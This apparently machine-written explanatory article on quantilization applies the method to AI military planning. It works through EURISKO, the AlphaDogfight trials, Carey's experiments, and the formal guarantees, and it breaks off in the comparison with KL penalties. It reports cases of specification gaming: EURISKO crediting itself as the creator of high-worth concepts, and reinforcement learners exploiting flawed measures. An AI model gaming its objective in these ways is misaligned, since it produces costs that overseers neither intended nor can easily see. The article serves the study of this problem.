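# Quantilizing over human military plans to limit the unforeseen costs of war

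## Why might an AI war planner choose plans with unforeseen costs?

Military planning turns a political or strategic aim into orders that units can carry out. Teams of officers have long done this by hand, but by late 2026 AI systems do part of it. An AI system that searches for the best plan by some measure of success, such as ground taken or time saved, can choose a plan with costs that the measure doesn't count. Quantilization is a method from AI safety research for limiting this danger. A quantilizer ranks the plans that a trusted source, here human military staffs, would plausibly write, then picks one at random from the best few percent instead of searching for the highest-scoring plan.

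### How a staff makes a plan

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information for a commander, work out what the force could do, and write the orders. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) traces the institution to commanders' inability to absorb all the intelligence, the condition of every friendly unit, the terrain and the state of supply while continually making decisions. Each section of the staff therefore tracks part of this information and turns it into a judgment the commander can use, called a running estimate.

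The staff calls each candidate plan a course of action. Suppose a brigade has orders to seize a river crossing within three days. One course of action might send the main force straight at the bridge at night. Another might send a battalion across by boat upstream to take the bridge from behind, and a third might cut the defenders' supply road and wait.

The staff gets from the order to these options by following doctrine, the published principles and procedures by which armed forces plan and fight. The US manual for planning operations that involve several services is Joint Publication 5-0. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines joint planning as working out how to use military capabilities in time and space to reach objectives "within an acceptable level of risk". The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* follows the manual's fixed order of steps: analyze the mission,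 develop courses of action, wargame them against the enemy's likely moves, compare them, get one approved, and write the plan. *Joint Planning*, which replaced the manual's 2011 edition, requires the combatant commands, the highest US field headquarters, to offer several feasible options.

US joint doctrine requires each course of action to pass five tests. It must be adequate, able to accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. It must be feasible with the available time, space and resources, and acceptable, with a likely gain that justifies the cost and risk. It must also be distinguishable from the other options, so that the commander has a real choice, and complete, specifying who does what, where, when, how and why. The Sri Lanka Navy teaches almost the same list. A plan to cross the river in boats the brigade does not have is not feasible. A plan that loses half the brigade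 to take the bridge is probably not acceptable, though that depends on what the bridge is worth.

Acceptability matters most here because it has no formula. Officers apply it using whatever they know about the law, the allies, the weather and next month's ammunition. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) gives the example of reinforcing one line of effort, which may win a local success but leave another line to run out of strength too early. Hochfellner counts experience, creativity and judgment as part of the planner's craft, alongside method. Much of the knowledge officers use to judge whether a plan is too costly may therefore never be written down.

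### AI in staff work by late 2026

The Pentagon has put AI into several parts of this process. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir, whose software underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System for command and targeting, lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the system's basic capabilities. On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, a set of human-supervised AI agents for operational planning, targeting and decision support, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The combatant commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project.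 According to the release, the system does not select or strike targets on its own.

Richards and Arrington report two more signs of the shift. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its in-house AI platform, where staff can use it for document-heavy planning and logistics work. In a 2025 Air Force trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute. Outsiders can't easily judge how good such systems are in general. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who work on these systems in South Korea, say in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy keeps most of the technical detail from the public.

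The problem described below arises in systems that generate a great many options, score each one and keep whichever scores highest. A chatbot that drafts three options from a prompt does not search very hard, and its drafts will mostly resemble plans that people have written before. The Agent Network release does not describe how its agents rank the options they present.

### What the objective leaves out

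To search for a plan, an AI planner needs a measure of success to rank plans by, called the stated objective. For the river crossing, it might be the number of hours until the brigade holds both banks. For other operations, it might be square kilometers taken or targets destroyed. Any such measure omits things, and harm that it does not count is an unmodeled cost. The number of hours does not measure whether the bridge can still carry trucks afterward, whether the town has water, or how many shells remain.

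If a plan has score S and unmodeled cost C, measured in the same units, its real worth is S − C. A maximizer, a system that always picks the option with the highest score, chooses by S alone, and this causes two problems.

The simpler reason is that an AI planner has no incentive to conserve anything its objective omits. Suppose one plan takes the crossing in 40 hours with artillery stocks intact, and another takes it in 39 hours by firing the shells that the neighboring division needs next week. A planner that ranks plans only by hours will choose the second. No staff officer would call that a good trade, because officers know about the neighboring division, which the score leaves out.

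The other reason is that a program can consider far more plans than a human staff can. Suppose one plan in 10,000 outscores every ordinary plan but has a very large C. A staff that writes three courses of action has about a 0.03 percent chance of including such a plan. A program that samples 1,000 plans has roughly a 10 percent chance, and one that samples 100,000 is almost certain to find at least one. A maximizer will choose such a plan whenever it finds one. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A flaw in the objective that rarely affects the choice among a few plans can determine the choice among many thousands.

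The argument holds only if high scores and hidden costs go together near the top of the ranking, and often they will not. A quick crossing, for example, may spare both armies and the town, in which case searching harder improves the plans considerably before it starts to make them worse. How often the very best-scoring war plans score well because of something nobody counted is an empirical question, and the cases below are only weak evidence because they come from games and simulators.

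Planners should add to the objective any missing costs that someone can name in advance, but this does nothing about costs no one has thought of. The commander can also refuse a bad plan, as Agent Network's designers intend. A commander will catch a plan to shell the waterworks, but subtler costs are harder to catch in a few seconds. If the system shows only its three top-scoring options, all three may share the same defect.

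### EURISKO's fleets, 1981 and 1982

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO to discover concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how he used the program to design fleets for a science-fiction wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about weapons, armor, fuel and agility. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game. The program then designed pairs of fleets, simulated battles between them, compared the winner with the loser, and wrote general design rules that would have favored the winner. It tested those rules in further battles. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) counts about 10,000 battles in total.

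One of EURISKO's rules of thumb was to try extreme cases of anything that seemed interesting. Lenat's companion paper, *Nature of Heuristics II* (1983), reports that the program used this rule heavily in fleet design, and that the final fleet consisted mostly of near-identical ships with almost minimal agility and maximal armor. By Johnson's account, most human entrants brought about 20 agile, lightly armored ships with one enormous gun each, while EURISKO brought 96 ships, most of them slow. In its first battle of the 1981 tournament, EURISKO lost 50 ships in four rounds of fire, but it sank 19 of its opponent's 20 and won with 46 left. Its fleet also included a tiny unarmed vessel so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it, an idea from a simulated battle in which one lifeboat outlasted everything else in its fleet.

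The program won the national tournament, though Lenat had never played the game. The organizers then changed the rules, which nullified most of the fleet's unusual features. According to Lenat, the new rules opened up a different set of combinations, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet. One important ship in that fleet had massive firepower and no defense. The organizers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

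Two features of this story bear on war planning. One is that the first fleet won by accepting very heavy losses, which did not matter because its crews were imaginary and only the win counted in a single-elimination tournament. A real navy would have had people on those fifty ships. The inference from a game to a war is loose, but it shows how a measure of success can omit a cost that any admiral would count, even under rules that run to more than a hundred pages. The other is that when the organizers tried to repair the rules, they closed the gaps they had seen, and the search found others.

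EURISKO's win depended more on human guidance than its legend suggests. Lenat checked the program's results each morning, encouraged promising lines and weeded out mistakes, and he credited the win 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to the program. A clearer example of a gamed measure occurred inside EURISKO, which gave each of its concepts a number for its worth. Johnson reports that in one run the number for a new rule of thumb kept climbing, though the rule did nothing useful. It found the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator.

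### The AlphaDogfight trials, 2020

Nearly forty years later, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest for AI pilots in simulated close-range air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues, who built and ran the arena at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describe the August 2020 finals in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). Eight teams entered. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by sixteen kills to four. Its program then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The organizers say the program's aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks were the key to its success against the other programs. Against Banger, it won mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft first met.

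The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the program would fly straight at its opponent, firing, and veer off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots are not allowed to train that way. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) sets a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in air-to-air practice, and more at night or in bad weather. It also requires attackers to break off any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect once inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's angle from the target's tail, where zero is directly behind and 180 degrees is nose to nose. Within that range, the rule therefore bars gun attacks from the target's entire forward quarter.

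In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander explained that pilots cannot practice head-on gun shots because two aircraft pointing at each other may well collide. As a result, he wrote, most pilots do not habitually take the shot in combat either. Pilots also have a reason to keep their distance in combat, since they may fly into the debris of an enemy they destroy at very close range. Heron's program flew within the F-16's physical limits, but the contest did not hold it to these rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reported that the program gained an advantage by exploiting habits that pilots form under training rules.

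This fits the pattern of an unmodeled cost rather well. The objective was to shoot down the other aircraft, with no comparable weight on the danger of near misses, and the winning program took that risk repeatedly. The Air Force had learned to respect the danger and had written rules about it. The human pilot's restraint reflected this knowledge, which was missing from the objective.

This case is limited evidence. The rules were training rules, which protect people and aircraft in peacetime, and a commander at war might accept the risk, especially with an uncrewed aircraft. The tactic was also only part of the program's advantage. The Navy commander also credited its efficient use of energy and its freedom from the strain of hard turns, and the program had perfect information about both aircraft at every moment. It is unknown how much of the 5–0 score came from the forbidden shot. With noisy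 sensors, passes at 100 feet would presumably end in more collisions, so the simulator may have understated the tactic's danger. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the program manager, a former F-16 pilot, as saying the AI had beaten the human "in this limited environment". No one was at risk in it, and a duel between two aircraft is far simpler than a campaign.

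When the organizers, DeMay and colleagues, trained practice opponents, they could give a program extra rewards along the way for behavior that experts consider good. They warn that such rewards often encourage behavior that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". Adding more things to a planner's score can therefore create new gaps between what is scored and what is intended.

### Maximizing, satisficing and quantilizing

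If the highest-ranked plans are the most dangerous, a planner can avoid choosing them. The oldest version of this idea is satisficing, which means taking any option that meets a set threshold, such as any plan that secures the crossing within 60 hours. But satisficing doesn't limit which of the passing plans the system takes, so it could choose a 39-hour plan that ruins the neighboring division. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, raises the stranger worry that a satisficing system might build a maximizer to do the job for it, since maximizing is a very effective way to meet a threshold.

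Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, the probabilities with which a trusted source would produce each possible option. It ranks the options by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction, and draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the base were a staff's plans for the river crossing and the fraction were a tenth, the system would pick from the fastest tenth of what staffs would plausibly write, and no bad plan could become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base. Taylor's example of the danger was a program that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Quantilizing over war plans applies her general theory.

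Both historical cases suggest that a quantilizer would choose fewer unusual plans but would also win less often. One that started from the fleets of ordinary Traveller players would almost never have produced 96 heavily armored ships, and one that started from the habits of trained pilots would seldom have flown head-on at an opponent while firing. Each would probably have lost to the program that actually used the tactic.

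## How does a quantilizer choose a plan, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer's designers choose a base distribution, a stated objective and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives the probability p(a) that a human staff would produce plan a, and the objective gives that plan a score S(a). Because a plan's outcome is uncertain, S(a) is an expected score, such as the average number of hours the plan saves over many simulated runs of the river crossing.

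The quantilizer works down the ranking from the highest-scoring plan, adding up the plans' base probabilities until the total reaches q. It then draws one of the plans it has counted, choosing each with probability p(a)/q. Dividing by q makes these probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the brigade's staff would produce one of five plans, and a faster crossing scores higher:

| Plan | Hours to take the crossing | Human staff | Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
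|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 2% | 8% | 20% | 100% |
| B | 44 | 8% | 32% | 80% | 0% |
| C | 50 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 56 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 60 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average hours | | 55.1 | 47.2 | 43 | 39 |

With q = 0.25, the cutoff falls inside plan C. Plans A and B use up 10 of the 25 percentage points, which leaves room for only 15 of C's 20. C's probability is therefore 15/25, or 60 percent.

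The fraction q is a share of total probability, not of the number of plans. If q were a share of the number of plans, a program could write thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan and fill the top tenth of the list with them. Under a base distribution, those variations share the small probability that a staff would have given the original plan.

At q = 1, the quantilizer chooses each plan with the same probability as the staff would. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among plans a staff might write, as Ryan Carey of Oxford University notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). A plan that no staff would write has p(a) = 0, so no quantilizer will choose it, however well it scores.

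### Drawing plans in practice

An exact quantilizer needs a list of every possible plan with its probability, which nobody has. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a designer who can draw plans from the base distribution doesn't need the list. The system can draw 1,000 plans, rank them, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. Common plans appear more often in the sample, so the random pick gives them roughly the right weight.

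A staff that writes three courses of action for an operation won't write a thousand for a quantilizer to choose from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes drawing samples from a model trained on human writing and prompted with the task. For war planning, this would be an imitation model, trained to predict what human planners would write.

A planner can approximate a quantilizer with less work by drawing about 1/q plans and keeping the best one, which means drawing ten plans when q = 0.1. AI researchers call this best-of-n sampling. It does not always choose from the top tenth, because there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that all ten plans fall below it.

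Best-of-ten still has the same probability cap as the 0.1-quantilizer. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten drawn, and the chance of that is at most ten times its chance on a single draw. But best-of-ten performs worse. On average, its choice ranks about 9 percent of the way down from the top, while the exact 0.1-quantilizer's choice ranks 5 percent down. Matching that average would take 19 draws, which could make a bad plan up to 19 times as likely as on a single draw.

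More draws also require more computation. The system has to write and score ten plans to narrow the field by a factor of ten, and a hundred plans to narrow it by a factor of a hundred. This adds up quickly if scoring a plan means simulating a campaign. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing gains little over the underlying model for the computation it requires, and that any gain in power brings a matching loss of safety. A reader reasonably replied that the method is meant to be safer than a maximizer, not to make an imitation model safer.

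The guarantees that follow apply to an exact quantilizer. Carey points out that a real one learns from only a sample of human behavior and then only approximates the distribution it should draw from. Either error can make the results worse than the theorems guarantee.

### From the probability cap to a limit on cost

The quantilizer gives each plan a probability of p(a)/q, or something smaller if the plan falls at or below the cutoff. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing plan a:

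Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

A quantilizer caps the probability of choosing any given plan. If staffs would write a plan once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 100.

Now let C(a) be the plan's unmodeled cost, and assume for the moment that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum, over all plans, of Q(a) times C(a). Replacing each Q(a) with the larger number p(a)/q can only increase the sum:

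Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)C(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of taking a plan straight from the staff. So the quantilizer's expected unmodeled cost is at most 1/q times the staff's. MIRI gives this limit as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

This derivation doesn't depend on what the costs are, so the limit holds even for costs that nobody has thought of. The designers don't have to list the costs or guess which plans would cause them.

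The cap on every plan is also necessary if the limit is to hold for every possible pattern of cost. If a rule chose even one plan more often than p(a)/q allows, and all the unmodeled cost were in that plan, the rule's expected cost would be more than 1/q times the staff's.

The same reasoning addresses the worry that a satisficing system might build a maximizer to do its job. Handing a decision to an unrestricted optimizer is itself a plan, and MIRI argues that the quantilizer will hardly ever choose it if staffs would hardly ever write such a plan.

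Choosing a plan by lottery is safer than always taking the plan that ranks exactly one percent from the top, because the fixed rule could raise a plan's probability from one in a million to one. If that plan were a disaster, the system would choose it every time, and the staff's good record with its other plans would be no protection.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues compare the lottery to a standard way of protecting quicksort from bad inputs. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, is fast on most lists but very slow on a few arrangements. Programmers who can't rule those out shuffle the list first, so that no particular arrangement is reliably slow. The lottery helps when the bad plans are at the very top of the ranking, where an optimizer picks, but it would achieve nothing if they were scattered through the ranking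 at random.

### A plan that goes wrong once in a thousand times

Suppose one staff plan in 1,000 ranks first on the stated objective and has an unmodeled cost of 1,000, while every other plan has an unmodeled cost of 1.

| Method | Chance of the costly plan | Expected unmodeled cost | Upper limit from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 0.1% | about 2 | about 2 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | about 11 | about 20 |
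| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | about 101 | about 200 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 | none |

For the 0.1-quantilizer, the sum is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99. Drawing ten plans and keeping the best gives almost the same result, 10.95. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that more draws make a rare exploit easier to find. A thousand draws would include the costly plan about 63 percent of the time.

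Both quantilizers have an average cost a little over half their limit. The limit allows for the staff's entire average cost coming from plans in the top slice. In this example only half of it does, and the other half comes from the ordinary cost of 1 that nearly every plan carries. If the ordinary plans cost nothing, the staff's average would be 1 and the 0.1-quantilizer's would be 10, which is exactly its limit.

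A maximizer has no limit because 1/q grows without bound as q approaches zero. In this example, the top slice already contains only the costly plan at q = 0.001, so the quantilizer chooses it every time. A designer therefore wants q to be much larger than the share of staff plans that are disasters, though nobody will know that share exactly.

The figure of 11 is an average. In any single operation, a commander using the 0.1-quantilizer has a 99 percent chance of a cost of 1 and a 1 percent chance of a cost of 1,000. If 1,000 stands for a lost division, the quantilizer makes that loss a hundred times less likely than a maximizer would and ten times more likely than the staff would, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller. The calculation also covers only one choice of plan, and the costs of repeated choices over a campaign can add up to much more.

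### Why no other rule scores better under the same cap

A system could obey the probability cap in many ways, for instance by ignoring the scores and copying the staff. Taylor proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all the rules that obey the cap.

In the proof, each plan can receive at most p(a)/q of the probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. In the five-plan example with q = 0.25, the limit is 8 percent for plan A and 32 percent for plan B. To get the fastest crossing on average, the designer gives A and B as much as their limits allow and gives the remaining 60 percent to C, which is within C's limit. Any other assignment would move some probability from a faster plan to a slower one. A quantilizer assigns probability in this same way, starting with the best plan and working down.

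The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about which plans carry the unmodeled costs. A designer who did know something could do better. If disasters were concentrated in the top one percent of the ranking, the designer could exclude that part and draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the 1-in-1,000 example, this would avoid the costly plan. But because the slice is thinner, each plan in it would be about 11 times as likely as under the staff, instead of 10. If the designer were wrong and the disasters lay at the 95th percentile, excluding the top would lower the expected score and make the disasters slightly more likely.

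The theorem does not settle which q to use either. If k is the staff's average unmodeled cost, a quantilizer's real worth is on average at least its expected score minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the expected score and k/q. In an invented example, the speed of staff plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 hours, and their unmodeled cost averages the equivalent of 2 hours.

| Fraction kept | Hours gained over the average staff plan | Largest possible unmodeled cost | Guaranteed net gain |
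|---|---|---|---|
| All (copy the staff) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Half | 8.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A quarter | 12.7 | 8 | 4.7 |
| A tenth | 17.5 | 20 | −2.5 |
| A hundredth | 26.7 | 200 | −173.3 |

The third column gives the largest possible expected cost over many draws, not the cost of the worst single plan. On these figures, keeping about a quarter of the plans gives the best guarantee, and a 0.1-quantilizer has a slightly worse guarantee than copying the staff. Each halving of q doubles the possible cost but, on a bell curve, gains fewer hours than the one before. With a smaller k, the best q would be smaller too. The guarantee describes the worst case, so a designer who thought that hidden costs had little to do with speed would expect the top tenth to do much better than −2.5, and might reasonably choose it.

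### When the score leaves out benefits as well as harms

So far, the stated objective could overrate a plan but never underrate it. Real staff plans may also do good that the score misses, and Carey worked out what happens to the guarantee in that case. In his version, a plan's real worth is its score plus an omitted value, which is negative for unscored harm and positive for unscored good.

He assumes that the omitted value of the human plans averages at least −k. He reasons that good teachers may leave something out of their instructions but will still do it when they demonstrate the task. For example, officers may forget to tell an AI planner to leave the waterworks alone, but most of the plans they write will leave it alone. The guarantee then depends on how high or low the omitted value of a single plan can be.

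If there is an upper limit c on the unscored good that any plan can do, the quantilizer's expected real worth is at least

(expected score) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With c = 0 this is Taylor's guarantee. For a 0.1-quantilizer the last term is 9c, which can be large. The term is there because hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the staff's average. Suppose 90% of staff plans each do 1 unit of unscored good and the other 10% each do 9 units of unscored harm. These effects average to zero, so the staff's record shows no net harm. But if the harmful plans score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose one of them every time and do 9 units of unscored harm.

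Carey proved that under an upper limit of this kind, no other rule has a better worst case than a quantilizer with a suitable q. The condition seems to fit many tactical problems. If a river crossing is scored on speed, the score mostly leaves out things that can go wrong, such as a wrecked bridge or an empty ammunition dump, and it is hard to think of a large unscored benefit that only slow crossings have. Applying the theorem to war is an inference, however, since Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game.

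Suppose instead that the possible harm is limited but the possible good is not. A maximizer's real worth is then at least the best available score minus the worst possible harm, and copying the staff yields at least the staff's average score minus k. Carey showed that one of these two always gives the best guarantee, never a quantilizer in between. Routing supply trucks well behind the front might be such a problem. If the best route saves 30 hours and the worst unscored harm equals 10 hours, a maximizer guarantees a net gain of 20, while copying the staff guarantees only −2 when k is 2. If the worst harm equaled 200 hours, a maximizer would guarantee only −170, and copying the staff would be better.

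If unforeseen harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only a rule that chooses each plan exactly as often as the staff does has any guarantee. Any other rule must choose some plan more often than the staff does and another less often. The first plan might carry an enormous harm, and the second a benefit large enough to cancel it out in the staff's average. People could not then detect the danger from the human record, and the rule would produce more of the harm and less of the benefit than the staff does.

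This last case is the most worrying in strategic decisions. Half of a staff's plans for a border crisis might include a two-day halt before the main attack, which sometimes gives the other government time to back down. A quantilizer that ranks the plans by speed will discard nearly all of those with a halt. Any plan it chooses is one a human staff could have written, and none has become more than 1/q times as likely, but the system has removed most of the halts that could have prevented a war. MIRI acknowledges a version of this problem, reporting Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

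Quantilizing therefore seems better suited to conducting a limited operation than to deciding whether to start or widen a war. This is a judgment about which of Carey's conditions holds, and no experiment supports it.

Taylor's inequality doesn't require an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action. A comment under Jermyn's post is slightly wrong to say that the guarantee disappears without one. A single plan can be arbitrarily costly, provided that the average cost of the staff's plans is finite, and the guarantee is useful if 1/q times that average is tolerable. The upper limit in Carey's theorem is on omitted good.

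### When the best plans are the costly ones

Even when the guarantee holds, it may not be very useful. A quantilizer is well suited to a set of plans in which many are mediocre and harmless, a smaller group are good and still harmless, and a few score very high but have very high unmodeled costs. With a well-chosen q, the top slice includes all the good, harmless plans, and the costly ones make up only a small part of the slice.

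If q is too large, the slice includes many mediocre plans, and the commander does little better than by taking whatever the staff wrote. If q is too small, the slice contains only the costly plans at the far right of the chart, as in the 1-in-1,000 example at q = 0.001.

No choice of q works when cost rises with score across the whole range of plans, because whatever earns the score also does the damage. Suppose a planner ranks plans for a siege by how soon the garrison surrenders, and the fastest plans all work by cutting off the town's food and water. The top tenth will be nearly as harmful as the highest-scoring plan, so drawing from it at random hardly helps, and the planner needs a different objective.

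A quantilizer's top slice can consist entirely of disasters only if human staffs write disastrous plans at least a fraction q of the time. Suppose one staff plan in ten costs 1,000 and ranks above the rest, which cost 1 each. The staff's average cost is 100.9, so the guarantee limits the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost to ten times that, or 1,009. The quantilizer stays within this limit even though it picks a disastrous plan, costing 1,000, every time.

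*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, gives a general reason to expect the highest-scoring plan to have hidden costs. Neth discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a planner divides limited resources among several good things, but the measure of success counts only some of them. If the highest-scoring plan left any resources in an uncounted good, the planner could move them into a counted one and score higher. So under that plan, every uncounted good is at its lowest possible level. For the brigade, the uncounted goods would include spare shells and an intact bridge.

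But this doesn't always make things worse overall. In one of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty compete for the same resources and only happiness counts toward the score. If there are 3 units of each at the start, maximizing happiness leaves about 4.25 units of it and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If there are only 2 units of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. The outcome depends on how good the starting point was and how much the neglected things matter. The model also describes where maximizing ends up in the long run, but not how far down the ranking the damage extends, which a quantilizer's designer needs to know.

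*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as a system selects harder for a measured reward, true value may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The paper shows that for best-of-n sampling and similar methods, true value changes direction at most once, so a designer who can measure true value can search for the best setting efficiently. That works for a chatbot whose answers people can grade. But nobody can measure the true value of a few hundred war plans by carrying them out, so a military designer would have to choose q largely by judgment.

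A system could exclude mediocre plans by keeping every plan that scores close to the best, say within 5 percent, instead of keeping a fixed share of the probability. But this gives up the probability cap. If only one plan comes within 5 percent of the best score, the system will choose it every time. Everitt and colleagues get a guarantee from a score threshold by assuming that high-scoring options are plentiful. In their setting, scores run from 0 to 1 and at most 0.1 percent of the options have false scores. A threshold of about 0.97 then leaves at least 3 percent of the options to draw from, and even if these include all the false ones, the loss compared with the best possible choice is at most about 0.06. A system that maximized the score could lose nearly everything under the same conditions. War plans might satisfy the assumption when many different approaches work about equally well,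 but would not when one approach beats all the others.

Designers can try to make good plans plentiful by capping the score. If every crossing within 48 hours gets full marks, using the neighboring division's shells to save another nine hours doesn't raise a plan's score. Suppose a fifth of staff plans meet that mark. Taylor's definition divides the probability among tied plans in proportion to how often staffs write them, so a rare and costly plan in that group becomes only five times as likely as before, however small q is. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the expected unmodeled cost would be about 6. Someone still has to judge beforehand that safe plans can reach the mark, and may be wrong. The brigade also gives up any benefit of a faster crossing.

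## How does quantilizing compare with other ways of restraining an optimizer?

The simplest alternatives to quantilizing are to copy people outright or to maximize the score. In 2019, Carey compared both with quantilizing on three simulated tasks. He knew exactly what he wanted in each task, but gave the AI systems a flawed measure of it.

| Task | Flawed measure | What Carey wanted | Human demonstrations |
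|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each moment | Reach the finish line quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Hop far without falling | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey trained the maximizers by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They gamed the flawed measure in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, and the one-legged robot leaned forward and fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

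Carey built a quantilizer by ranking the human attempts on the flawed measure, keeping the top fraction q, and training a neural network to imitate only those. His description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but his chart of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true performance in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat a network that imitated all the human attempts, but those with a larger q were not much better than the network. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the network. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because that was the only task in which the quantilizer's guarantee applied.

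A shortage of examples may explain much of this. One percent of 380 pinball games is about four, while one percent of the Hopper attempts is 38. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not clearly raise even the game score, so the networks were probably failing to copy the better games. Hopper's flawed measure was also a good guide to how well human players did, since those who leaned forward tended to do better. A modern imitation model would copy far more accurately than these small networks, but a military designer with only a few dozen good plans to learn from would still face the same shortage.

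Other researchers had combined imitation with optimization by adding a system's points for a high score to its points for resembling the demonstrations. Carey proved that this method can cause unlimited losses when the score is wrong, because a high enough score can make up for the points the system loses by picking a plan that no human would ever choose.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually restrain them with a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to earn a high predicted reward, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. KL divergence measures that movement. If p(a) is the base probability of plan a and Q(a) is the new probability, the divergence is

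Σ Q(a) log(Q(a)/p(a))

Like a quantilizer, a KL penalty rules out plans that no human would write, because giving any probability to a plan with zero base probability would make the divergence infinite. But the penalty is much weaker against plans that a human would write very rarely.

Suppose a staff would write a certain plan once in a million attempts, and a system chooses it 10 percent of the time, leaving the other plans in their usual proportions. The system's KL divergence from the staff's distribution is 0.1 × log(100,000) + 0.9 × log(0.9), or about 1.06 nats. A quantilizer makes each plan above its cutoff 1/q times as likely, so its divergence is log(1/q), which equals 1.06 when q is about 0.35. With that q, the quantilizer chooses the plan at most about three times in a million.

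Suppose the staff has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a plan with an unmodeled cost of 1,000,000, and all other plans have none. The staff's average cost is then 1. The quantilizer's average is less than 3, while the system with the KL budget can average 100,000. The KL budget allows this because KL divergence is an average of logarithms, which grow slowly. Even choosing the one-in-a-million plan every time gives a divergence of only 13.8 nats, the same as a quantilizer that keeps the top millionth of the distribution.

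A KL limit allows such a choice without requiring it. What a system actually does depends on the scores. If it maximizes its expected score minus β times the divergence, the best distribution is

Q(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(S(a)/β)

The number β sets how many points of score the system must gain to justify each extra nat. Suppose β is one hour and all plans take the same time except a one-in-a-million plan. That plan has a 10 percent chance of being selected if it is 11.6 hours faster than the rest, and a 99.8 percent chance if it is 20 hours faster. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, so the size of the top plan's lead doesn't affect its chance of selection.

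*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. A model can give three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst answer gets the highest score. The table applies several methods to these numbers. In the last column, the worst answer's score is 6.4 instead of 0.64.

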